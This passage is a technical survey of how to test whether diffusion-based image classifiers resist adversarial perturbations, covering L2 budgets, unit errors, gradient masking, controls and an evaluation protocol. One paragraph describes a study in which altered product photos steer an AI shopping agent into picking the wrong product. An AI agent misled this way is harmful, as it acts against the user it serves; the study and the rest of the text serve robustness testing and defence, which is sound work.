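A plain diffusion classifier should give much steadier answers, because it sums its errors over all noise levels. Chen and colleagues found that its gradients hardly change from run to run, but they did not measure how often its labels change, and no other study of these classifiers appears to have done so. What follows is therefore inferred from the design.

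Suppose the gap in denoising error between "cat" and "dog" is 1.0 for the original picture and shrinks linearly to zero at a distance of 0.5, and that random draws shift the gap by a standard deviation of 0.1. The original is ten standard deviations from a mistake, so its label practically never changes. At a distance of 0.4 the classifier is wrong about 2% of the time, and at 0.6 about 98%. The labels are random only in a band about 0.2 wide, but HopSkipJump makes nearly all its queries in that band, with probes about a thousandth of the band's width. This amount of noise would barely affect clean accuracy, yet it could make the attack fail almost completely.

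If every noise level contributes equally, using eight levels instead of 1,000 raises the standard deviation in this example about elevenfold. The classifier would then mislabel the unmodified picture about 19% of the time. Likelihood maximisation should also make the labels less stable, because each of its five steps uses a single random draw.

PopSkipJump would be the natural attack to try, but no published study appears to have run it on a diffusion classifier, perhaps partly because it would take so much computation. At a million queries per picture and 1,000 network evaluations per second, testing the multi-head version with 1,000 noise levels on 512 pictures would take about 16 years.

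### Repeated queries, majority votes and fixed seeds

Submitting the same picture many times is the test for whether randomness is a problem that takes the least compute. One can count how often the label changes, both for the original and for the point where the attack got stuck. If the original's label never changes but the stuck point is misclassified in half of its runs, the attack has probably reached the blurred boundary and can't follow it. If the stuck point is always classified correctly, an earlier binary search probably went wrong. Repeated queries show where the attack failed, but not whether a shorter adversarial perturbation exists.

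Majority votes over repeated queries help more, because they let the attack follow the boundary of the averaged classifier. If a wrong label wins the vote by a clear margin, that is good evidence of a real weakness, since the classifier gets that image wrong on most runs. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because votes work well far from the boundary, where one label clearly dominates, but are less reliable near it. An attacker needs about 1,700 queries to tell a 52% chance of a label from an even one with 95% confidence. Using the same number of queries for every vote therefore wastes queries on easy points and still provides too few near the boundary, where accurate votes matter most.

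Resetting the seed before every query lets HopSkipJump work as designed, with its usual number of queries. If it still finds no adversarial examples within the L2 budget, random answers can't be the reason. If it succeeds often, the next step is to test those examples with fresh seeds.

For a plain diffusion classifier, most of these examples should still work if the perturbation is made slightly larger. In the invented example, a picture on the average boundary fools half of the fresh runs, and one 0.1 past it fools about 98%. If so, a low success rate with fresh noise would have been a failure of the attack. For a purifier, many of the examples may fail, because each set of random draws changes the purified picture so much. The fixed-seed result would then overstate an attacker's chance of succeeding in one try.

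## How much does the perturbation budget decide the result?

A very small L2 budget can lower the attack success rate because few images have an adversarial example that close, even on an undefended network. Random labels and a short query limit can instead lower it by hiding adversarial examples that do exist. On CIFAR-10, attack success rates distinguish robust networks from ordinary ones very clearly at an L2 budget of 0.5, but barely at 0.05.

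### What each budget permits

Values in a stored image change in whole steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Changing n values by one step each gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of √n/255. At a budget of 0.05, √n can be at most 12.75, so at most 162 of the 3,072 values can change.

| L2 budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Values that can change by one level | Largest change to a single value |
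|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 levels | 162 | 12 levels |
| 0.1 | 0.46 levels | 650 | 25 levels |
| 0.25 | 1.15 levels | all 3,072 | 63 levels |
| 0.5 | 2.30 levels | all 3,072 | 127 levels |

In the first two rows, an evenly spread perturbation changes each value by less than half a level, so rounding restores the original image exactly. This matters only if the attacker saves the perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing them.

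Rounding can also make a perturbation longer. An evenly spread change of length 0.12 moves each value by 0.55 levels, which rounds up to one level and gives a length of 0.22. The length should therefore be measured after rounding. The attack in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by rounding the picture at every step.

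### The smallest perturbations that work

The DDN attack searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, rather than searching within a fixed budget. Each step follows the gradient, then sets the perturbation's length to 5% less than before if the image is already misclassified, or 5% more if it isn't. The perturbation therefore keeps crossing the decision boundary while its direction improves.

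Rony and colleagues ran DDN, the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool on three CIFAR-10 networks and kept the shortest perturbation for each picture.

| Network | Median shortest perturbation | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.12 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 0.58 | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training with DDN, L2 | 0.82 | 67.6% |

DeepFool alone would have produced very different results for the undefended network, with a median perturbation size of 0.42 and a robust accuracy of 38.3%. It stops soon after it finds an error and does little to shorten the perturbation.

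Better attacks have since changed these distances only slightly. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reports median distances of 0.61, 0.69 and 0.91 for three adversarially trained networks. Four older attacks came within 0.06 of those values when tuned separately for each image. This agreement suggests that the true distances are not much shorter. But when the Carlini and Wagner attack used one setting for all images, its median on the first network rose from 0.67 to 0.86, so poor tuning can make a network look considerably more robust than it is.

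Different implementations of the same attack can also give significantly different results, as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found by comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Many return the last image they generated, even if an earlier one was better.

### Where robust and ordinary networks part

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, measured robust accuracy at several small budgets. Their attack, FAB, later became part of AutoAttack. It treats the boundary with each wrong class k as flat and estimates its distance as

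d_k = |f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖,

where f_k is the score for class k and f_y the score for the correct class. FAB moves towards the nearest boundary, staying as close to the original picture as it can. Once the label changes, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves d_k unchanged, so the scale of the scores can't stop the attack.

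The table compares an undefended network with one adversarially trained for L2. Values marked "about" are linear interpolations between measured points, and the success rates are approximate because Croce and Hein attacked only 500 images.

| L2 budget | Undefended: robust accuracy | Undefended: attack success | Trained: robust accuracy | Trained: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
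| 0.05 | about 79% | 12% | about 78% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 23% | about 75% | 8% |
| 0.25 | about 31% | 65% | 65.6% | 19% |
| 0.5 | below 8% | above 91% | 48.0% | 41% |

At a budget of 0.05, the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, because the undefended one starts with higher clean accuracy and loses little of it. The attack success rates still differ, but a 4% rate could also come from an undefended network and an attack that misses two thirds of the adversarial examples. At 0.5, an attack would have to be much worse, missing about 96% of them, to produce a 4% rate on the undefended network. The failures of earlier attacks show that this can happen.

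A budget of 0.1 separates the networks weakly and 0.25 separates them well, provided the attack finds nearly the shortest perturbations. Weaker attacks need a larger budget. HopSkipJump's median perturbation on an undefended ResNet was 0.21 after 5,000 queries, so at a budget of 0.1 it would fail on most images even though the network has no defence.

If the success rate grows in proportion to the budget, the attack that fooled the plain diffusion classifier on 17.7% of images at an L2 budget of 0.5 might succeed on about 2% at 0.05. A near-zero rate at 0.05 would therefore be consistent with the higher rate at 0.5, and it would not show that the classifier is more robust than an adversarially trained network.

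### Two unit errors

The usual L2 budget of 0.5 assumes 32 by 32 pixel images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Diffusion models often use values from −1 to 1, which doubles the L2 distance between any two images. An attack limited to 0.5 on that scale therefore has a budget of only 0.25 on the usual scale. For Croce and Hein's adversarially trained network, this mistake would raise the measured robust accuracy from 48.0% to 65.6%.

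The second error comes from resizing. Stable Diffusion was built for much larger pictures than those in CIFAR-10. Enlarging a picture from 32 to 512 pixels a side turns each pixel into 256 copies, so the squared length of a perturbation grows 256-fold and its length 16-fold. (The factor is somewhat smaller for sharp changes if the resizing is smooth, because smooth resizing blurs them.) A limit of 0.5 on the original picture therefore corresponds to 8 on the enlarged one. If the limit stays at 0.5 after enlargement, the largest allowed change is equivalent to 0.031 at the original size, which is enough to change 63 values by one grey level each. A limit of 0.05 on the enlarged picture would be too small to change a single value of the original by one grey level.

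This conversion is exact only for perturbations made at the original size and then enlarged. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged image directly can also use patterns too fine for a 32×32 image to hold, and some networks may be sensitive to them.

To compare images of different sizes, Dong and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values in the image. This normalised distance doesn't change when an image is enlarged, but it still depends on the scale of the pixel values.

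### The Truth Maximized Diffusion Classifier

The Truth Maximized Diffusion Classifier (2024) is a Stable Diffusion classifier with further training that reduced its denoising error on perturbed CIFAR-10 images under the correct label. It reached 86.05% robust accuracy against a transfer attack with a stated L2 limit of 0.05.

At a tenth of the usual budget, one would expect undefended networks to do nearly as well. They did much worse.

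| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, stated L2 limit 0.05 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 90.51% | 37.52% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.10% | 31.42% | 68% |
| WideResNet50 | 98.05% | 23.98% | 76% |
| Diffusion classifier without further training | 89.44% | 81.18% | 9% |
| Truth Maximized Diffusion Classifier | not given | 86.05% | unknown |

The developers don't state the pixel scale or image size to which the perturbation budget applied. AutoAttack computed the perturbations on the ResNet50, so the budget presumably applied to that network's input, before any enlargement for Stable Diffusion.

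Neither of the two unit errors easily explains these results, because both normally make an attack weaker than the stated limit suggests, and this attack was stronger than expected. On Croce and Hein's undefended network, a 59% success rate takes a perturbation of about 0.22, more than four times the stated limit. The ResNet50 may have been unusually fragile, perhaps because it took enlarged images and was sensitive to fine patterns, or the perturbations may have been larger than 0.05 on the usual scale.

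Two other results make larger perturbations seem more likely. JEM, the older generative classifier, kept 26.56% accuracy, almost the same as the 26.37% that Chen and colleagues measured at a budget of 0.5. The two other undefended networks lost more of their correct labels than the ResNet50 did, although perturbations usually work best on the network they were made for. The developers may have attacked those networks directly, which would also explain the second result, but their description says that all the classifiers received the ResNet50's adversarial examples.

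The true budget was large enough to fool ordinary networks, whatever its exact size, so a tiny budget can't be the main reason for the 86.05% accuracy. The reliance on a transfer attack is a bigger problem. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, the version without further training scored 79.52% against AutoAttack's perturbations but 42.30% against those from 40 steps of PGD on the same ResNet50. AutoAttack's perturbations evidently transfer poorly, plausibly because the attack stops perturbing an image once the ResNet50 misclassifies it. The developers report no PGD test under L2, so their L2 figures could also be much too high.

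The five-point gain from further training calls for some caution too, because the training images used the same attack as the test images. The developers also saved several checkpoints and reported the one with the highest test-set accuracy, at 200 steps. By 3,000 steps, accuracy under the L∞ limit had fallen below that of the model without further training.

### One point or a whole curve

In an invented example, two classifiers label the same 100 pictures correctly, and a good attack finds the shortest adversarial perturbation for each picture.

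| L2 budget | Classifier A: still correct | Classifier B: still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 75 |
| Median shortest perturbation | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Testing only at a budget of 0.1 would give an attack success rate of 5% for both. The median shows the difference because it is the budget at which half of the images are misclassified.

The median is still only one point on the curve, and it can also be misleading. Dong and colleagues attacked two defended CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ with BIM, a close relative of PGD. Random self-ensemble, which averages predictions over random noise, had a median distance of 0.018, compared with 0.016 for a network trained with a provable defence. But at the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the self-ensemble had a robust accuracy of only 23.5%, compared with 34.3% for the other network. The self-ensemble was much more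 accurate without an attack, but its accuracy fell faster as the budget grew.

A curve can also show that an attack is bad. Croce and Hein ran PGD and FAB, with 100 restarts each, on the same adversarially trained network.

| L2 budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under FAB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| 0.75 | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 1.0 | 33.0% | 21.0% |
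| 1.25 | 31.2% | 11.4% |

At an L2 budget of 0.25, PGD and FAB look equally good. By 1.25, PGD leaves almost three times as many pictures correctly classified as FAB does, and its curve has nearly stopped falling. When robust accuracy levels off like this, a failing attack is a more likely explanation than pictures that are very hard to attack, and FAB's results confirm it here.

Cinà and colleagues summarise a robust accuracy curve by the area under it. If the curve runs until accuracy reaches zero, this area equals the average perturbation length, counting images the model already misclassified as zero. To rate an attack, they compare its area with that of a hypothetical best attack, which uses the shortest successful perturbation any tested attack found for each image. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best attack everywhere and 0 if it finds no successful perturbations within the range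 of budgets.

Minimum-norm attacks such as DDN and FAB give the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget from one run, since one only has to count the perturbations shorter than each budget. On CIFAR-10, FAB with 100 restarts took about 12,100 seconds for 1,000 images, while PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets. A fixed-budget attack can also give a full curve if one searches for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image, as Dong and colleagues do.

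The main studies of diffusion classifiers do not appear to report such a curve for L2 attacks, although papers on certified accuracy routinely give results at several radii. Computing one would be manageable. Running 100 DDN steps on the multi-head classifier with 1,000 noise levels takes the equivalent of about 300,000 network evaluations per picture. At 1,000 evaluations per second, one card would process 512 pictures in just under two days. Fixing the noise during the search would keep DDN from shortening or lengthening a perturbation because random noise happened to change the label.

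## Which tests separate a robust classifier from a failed attack?

An attack can fail because of faulty code, useless gradients, too few steps or random outputs, and a different test detects each fault. Carlini and colleagues collected many of these tests in a 2019 checklist, but warned that a useless defence could still pass every item. Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen later defences, whose robustness had been overstated. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues wrote in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that researchers mostly neglected guidelines like the checklist.

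### Code that would fail on any model

A positive control detects the most basic faults in an attack by running it on a model known to be vulnerable, with the same budget, steps and queries. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defence is no evidence of robustness. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a good gradient attack should succeed on nearly every image at an L2 budget of 0.5 and on roughly two thirds at 0.25. HopSkipJump should succeed on more than half at either budget after 5,000 queries.

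Fooling an ordinary network is weak evidence that an attack will work on the defence, because an ordinary network has usable gradients and always gives the same picture the same label. A better control resembles the defence in everything except robustness. For the diffusion classifier, a good control is Chen and colleagues' multi-head network trained with the cross-entropy loss, which uses the same kind of random noise and takes the same compute to run but has a robust accuracy of 0%. If an attack can't fool that network, its failure on the diffusion classifier is not good evidence of robustness.

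The random-label experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues can serve as another control for decision-based attacks. If randomly replacing 5% of an undefended network's output labels makes the attack find much longer perturbations, the attack can't handle randomness.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing the protective parts of a defence and attacking what remains. If the stripped model still looks robust, a part that wasn't meant as protection is making the attack fail.

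### Gradients that carry no information

With a large enough budget, every attack should succeed. An L2 budget of 27.7 lets an attacker turn any CIFAR-10 picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label identical pictures better than chance, which is 10%. The test is to raise the budget until accuracy falls to 10% or lower. If accuracy levels off above 10%, or rises as the budget grows, the attack is failing.

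*Keep It Real* gives a clear example of a failed attack. It tested defences that compress and rebuild an ImageNet picture before an ordinary network labels it. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy was 79.20% without an attack. After 400 steps of PGD, it was 79.18% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 77.84% at twice that budget. The researchers then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and the attack did about equally well, so the real gradient had not helped it. When they computed gradients through a second network that imitated the compression, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 0.02%.

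A bad attack can also look good at a large budget, because any big enough change ruins a picture. The attack therefore has to beat random noise of the same size. *Keep It Real* also trained an imitation of a diffusion purifier and used it to attack 100 pictures. At 8/255, accuracy was 69% with the attack and 68% without it. At 64/255, the attack cut accuracy from 64% to 12%, but random noise cut it from 61% to 27%. Noise alone therefore accounts for most of the fall, but the attack did beat it, so the paper's conclusion that the gradients carried no usable signal is slightly too strong.

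An attack that reduces accuracy to chance at a large budget may still fail at a small one. The softmax may be saturated near the original image but give usable gradients further away. A random start at a distance of 5 could then escape the saturated region, while one at 0.5 could not.

This test is almost worthless for a decision-based attack, because the attack starts from a misclassified image and so always succeeds at a large enough budget, even if it never gets any closer to the original. A more informative test is whether the median distance keeps shrinking as the number of queries increases.

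### An attack that stopped too early

The usual check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack's success rate rises. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least ten random starting points. *Keep It Real* shows how much the number of steps can matter. The table gives the accuracy of another compression defence, CRDR in its most realistic setting, on 5,000 ImageNet images.

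| Steps of PGD | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.4% |
| 50 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.5% |
| 400 | 6.5% |

Ten steps overstate robust accuracy almost fourfold, and even the last doubling still lowers it by a point.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tests diffusion purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that looks at a shopping page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product so that the agent will choose it. One purifier, which adds the same amount of noise everywhere, kept 95% accuracy after 60 attack steps. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding one restart cut this to 80%.

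The 15-point fall was measured on only 20 pages, and its 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points. Lin and colleagues report only the combined effect of the extra steps and the restart, so it is unclear which made the difference. A second purifier lost just 2.5 points. Still, their main adaptive result for the first purifier, 50.8% on 60 pages under the worst of several perturbations, comes from the 60-step attack, so it may be too high.

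Accuracy that no longer falls as an attack takes more steps can still overstate robustness. Hyperprior's accuracy was about 79% after both ten and 400 steps, because the attack was stepping in useless directions. Running more steps can therefore detect an attack that was stopped too early, but not one that would fail however long it ran.

The same check applies to queries. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 of them.

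### Random answers

Fixing the noise is as useful a test for gradient attacks as it is for HopSkipJump. Carlini and colleagues think an attack that still fails with fixed noise is probably broken. That inference suits a defence that relies on randomness, but a diffusion classifier is supposed to be robust because of how it denoises, so it might withstand a good attack even with fixed noise. A failure therefore rules out only randomness as the cause, and an attack that succeeds must still be repeated with fresh noise.

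For gradient attacks on the random version, one can raise the number of EOT samples until the success rate stops rising. When Lin and colleagues went from two noise draws per step to eight, the fixed-level purifier's accuracy didn't change and the other purifier's fell by 2.5 points. Once the success rate is flat, more averaging won't help, but the average gradient may still point the wrong way. Wang and colleagues found adversarial examples by following a selected group of draws instead. For decision-based attacks, one can rerun the test with an attack designed for noise, such as PopSkipJump.

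### Masked gradients

If an attack fails because the defence's gradients are unreliable, an attack that doesn't use them may do better. The easiest one to try is a transfer attack, which makes the perturbations on another model and only tests them on the defence. In *Keep It Real*, perturbations made on the classifier alone, without the compression stage, cut Hyperprior's accuracy to 27% at 8/255, while the white-box attack on the full defence left it at 79%. This gap is strong evidence of gradient masking.

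The source model for a transfer attack should be as similar to the defence as possible, and it should misclassify its adversarial examples with high confidence, not just barely. Good source models for attacking a diffusion classifier are another diffusion classifier with different weights, a version of the defence with fewer noise levels, or the cross-entropy network described above. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since perturbations made for ordinary networks often don't work on diffusion classifiers anyway.

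Transfer tests can also include unperturbed pictures by mistake because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. This may have affected *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?*, which made its perturbations on a ResNet50 that kept 37.52% accuracy under attack. If the paper used AutoAttack's standard output, more than a third of the pictures it tested on the diffusion classifier had no perturbation.

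A decision-based attack is the other way to avoid gradients. The table compares its result with that of a white-box attack on the same images at the same budget.

| White-box attack | Decision-based attack | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The classifier is vulnerable at this budget | Count every picture that either attack fooled |
| Fails | Succeeds | Masked gradients, or an unsuitable loss | Repair the white-box attack and repeat it |
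| Succeeds | Fails | The decision-based attack was weak | Ignore its low rate, and check its queries and the label noise |
| Fails | Fails | Unsettled | Run the controls and the other tests |

A decision-based attack used alone often fails when the classifier is randomised. Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences generally did better than others against query-based attacks. If two attacks both fail, this is evidence of robustness only if each has succeeded on a suitable control, because they can fail for different reasons.

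The comparison should go picture by picture. Suppose a white-box attack fools 60 pictures and a decision-based attack fools 20, including five that the white-box attack missed. The correct count of fooled pictures is then 65. The white-box attack's gradients were probably misleading on those five, and perhaps on others that neither attack solved. The totals alone would not reveal this, because the attack with more access is expected to fool more pictures.

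### Six automatic warnings

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into measurements that a program can make while a gradient attack runs.

| Warning | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, across 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one |
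| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The picture fools the model used for the gradients but not the real defence |
| Unbounded failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation |

The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. An attack could therefore succeed but be counted as a failure, a flaw called silent success.

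The team then re-tested seven published defences on 100 pictures each and repaired the attacks according to the warnings.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack | Main warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradient |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Unstable loss, silent success |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable loss, incomplete optimisation |
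| Networks trained to differ | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unbounded failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Extra class for suspicious pictures | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unbounded failure |

The indicators correctly gave no warning for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. But Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations they already knew to be wrong, so we can't tell from these results how often the indicators would miss a new kind of fault. They acknowledge that an attack that triggers no warnings may still be too weak.

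The indicators can also flag evaluations on doubtful grounds. On each of six more recent robust models, the unbounded attack failed on at least two of the ten images tested, and on one model it failed on all ten. The team calls all six evaluations unreliable. However, an unbounded attack can get stuck far from the original image, so its failure doesn't show that the bounded attack missed an adversarial example within 8/255.

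If a diffusion classifier draws fresh noise each time it runs, the unstable-loss warning would partly measure that noise. Holding the noise constant would show whether the loss is also erratic from one image to the next.

### Faults that nobody thought to look for

The tests so far each look for a particular fault. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test that doesn't require knowing what the fault is. The test plants an adversarial example in the defence and checks whether the attack can find it.

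The test alters the defence's classifier separately for each test picture. It first samples slightly perturbed copies of the picture, usually 999 from inside the budget and one at its very edge. It then replaces the last layer of the defence's network with a new layer, trained to give one label to the original and the inner copies and another to the copy at the edge. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, the copy at the edge is an adversarial example by construction. The test then runs the defence's original attack on this altered classifier.

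An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the pictures. A purely random search provides a comparison. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let parts of the network change during the attack. With the bug fixed and the steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found it every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. Another evaluation did not account for the defence's own detector of adversarial examples. A new attack that accounted for it cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

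The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random search already succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defences, so a failing score is a reason to distrust an attack's success rate only when that rate is low.

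All 13 defences concerned L∞ perturbations, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the test may be difficult or impossible to build for classifiers based on the likelihoods of generative models. It may be easier to build for a diffusion classifier, which computes 10,000 denoising errors from ten labels and 1,000 noise levels. Once the noise is fixed, these errors could be the inputs to a new two-label layer. Sampling 1,000 copies of a picture would take about a million network evaluations with the multi-head version, or 17 minutes at 1,000 evaluations per second. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the new layer might depend on numerical differences too small for even a good attack to follow.

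### Too few pictures

A perfectly good attack can score zero by chance on a small sample. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n randomly chosen pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Pictures attacked, no successes | True success rate could be as high as |
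|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack count towards n. With a clean accuracy of 93.55%, this reduces a sample of 512 to 479, which makes little difference here.

The same limit applies to the checks. If doubling the steps produces no new successes on 100 pictures, it might still produce them on 3% of all pictures, which would matter a great deal if the claimed success rate were 1%. A larger sample doesn't fix a bad attack, however, because an attack that can't fool any classifier will score zero even on all 10,000 test pictures.

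### What thorough testing costs

Diffusion models make all of these tests compute-intensive. *Keep It Real* used two A100 graphics cards for two days to attack 64 ImageNet pictures behind a diffusion purifier, even though the purifier used only nine denoising steps and the attack ran only once per picture. At that rate, 512 pictures would take one card 32 days. The diffusion experiments used more than 2,000 of the project's nearly 5,000 GPU hours, and the study left out diffusion-based compression because of the compute it required. CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller, so tests on them should take less compute.

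Researchers can save computation by running fast attacks first, since a picture needs no further testing once any attack on it succeeds. They can then run the slow attack on a random sample of the remaining pictures. Suppose a fast attack succeeds on 80 of 480 pictures, and the slow one succeeds on 5 of 100 chosen randomly from the other 400. That suggests the slow attack would succeed on about 20 of the 400, so the estimated overall success rate is 100 out of 480, or 21%. Shortening the slow attack on every picture would also save computation, but it would bias the result in the defence's favour.

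### A protocol for L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5

The following plan is for the plain diffusion classifier with a multi-head network and 1,000 noise levels. The times assume one graphics card that runs 1,000 network evaluations per second.

1. Choose 512 test pictures at random. Measure all perturbations on the original 32 by 32 pictures with values from 0 to 1, which avoids the usual unit errors. Classify each unmodified picture 11 times with fresh noise, take the majority label, and record how often the label changes. This takes about an hour and a half.
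2. Fix the noise and run 100 steps of DDN, which searches for the shortest perturbation. Use the correct label's denoising error minus the lowest error of any wrong label as the loss, so that the softmax can't saturate. This takes just under two days and gives success rates for both budgets at once.
3. Repeat the search with 200 steps and a new random start on every picture that survived at 0.25, which takes about three days. If the success rate at either budget rises by more than a point, double the steps again.
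4. Rescale each perturbation to lengths of exactly 0.25 and 0.5, and classify the results 11 times with fresh noise. DDN stops at the boundary, where fresh noise would change the label about half the time. If many perturbations stop working, search again with fresh noise and 1, 4 and then 16 EOT samples per step.
5. Run the same attack on an undefended ResNet and, for 100 pictures, on a multi-head network trained with the cross-entropy loss. The second control takes about eight hours. If the attack does badly on either one, repair it and start again.
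6. Check that DDN eventually fools the classifier on every picture, and with much shorter perturbations than random noise needs.
7. Run HopSkipJump with fixed noise and 10,000 queries on 100 randomly chosen pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Record the distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries, and do the same on the ResNet. This takes nearly 12 days on one card, or a day and a half on eight.
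8. Test perturbations from the two control models and from an adversarially trained network at both budgets.
9. Count a picture as fooled if any perturbation within the budget changes its majority label under fresh noise.

For the Robust Diffusion Classifier, steps 2 to 4 should use exact gradients through all five steps of likelihood maximisation instead of BPDA.

AutoAttack has a success rate of about 17.7% on the same model at an L2 budget of 0.5. If the new attack's rate at that budget were far lower, it would have missed adversarial examples, whatever other tests it had passed. No comparable figure seems to exist for a budget of 0.25, but if the success rate grew in proportion to the budget, it would be about 9%.

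The report on such an evaluation should give counts as well as percentages. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 480 of 512 | 480 of 512 |
| Fooled by the white-box attack | 40 | 88 |
| Fooled only by a transfer attack | 1 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 8.5% | 18.8% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 6.4% to 11.4% | 15.5% to 22.5% |
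| Robust accuracy | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| Fooled only by HopSkipJump, out of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| White-box success rate on the undefended ResNet | 66% | 99.8% |

Readers also need the full curve of accuracy against budget, the attack's success rate after each doubling of steps or queries, and the results with fixed and fresh noise. They need to know how many noise levels the classifier uses, whether it includes likelihood maximisation, how many votes decide a label and when it draws new noise. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the code, the exact trained model and a single command that classifies an image using the complete defence.
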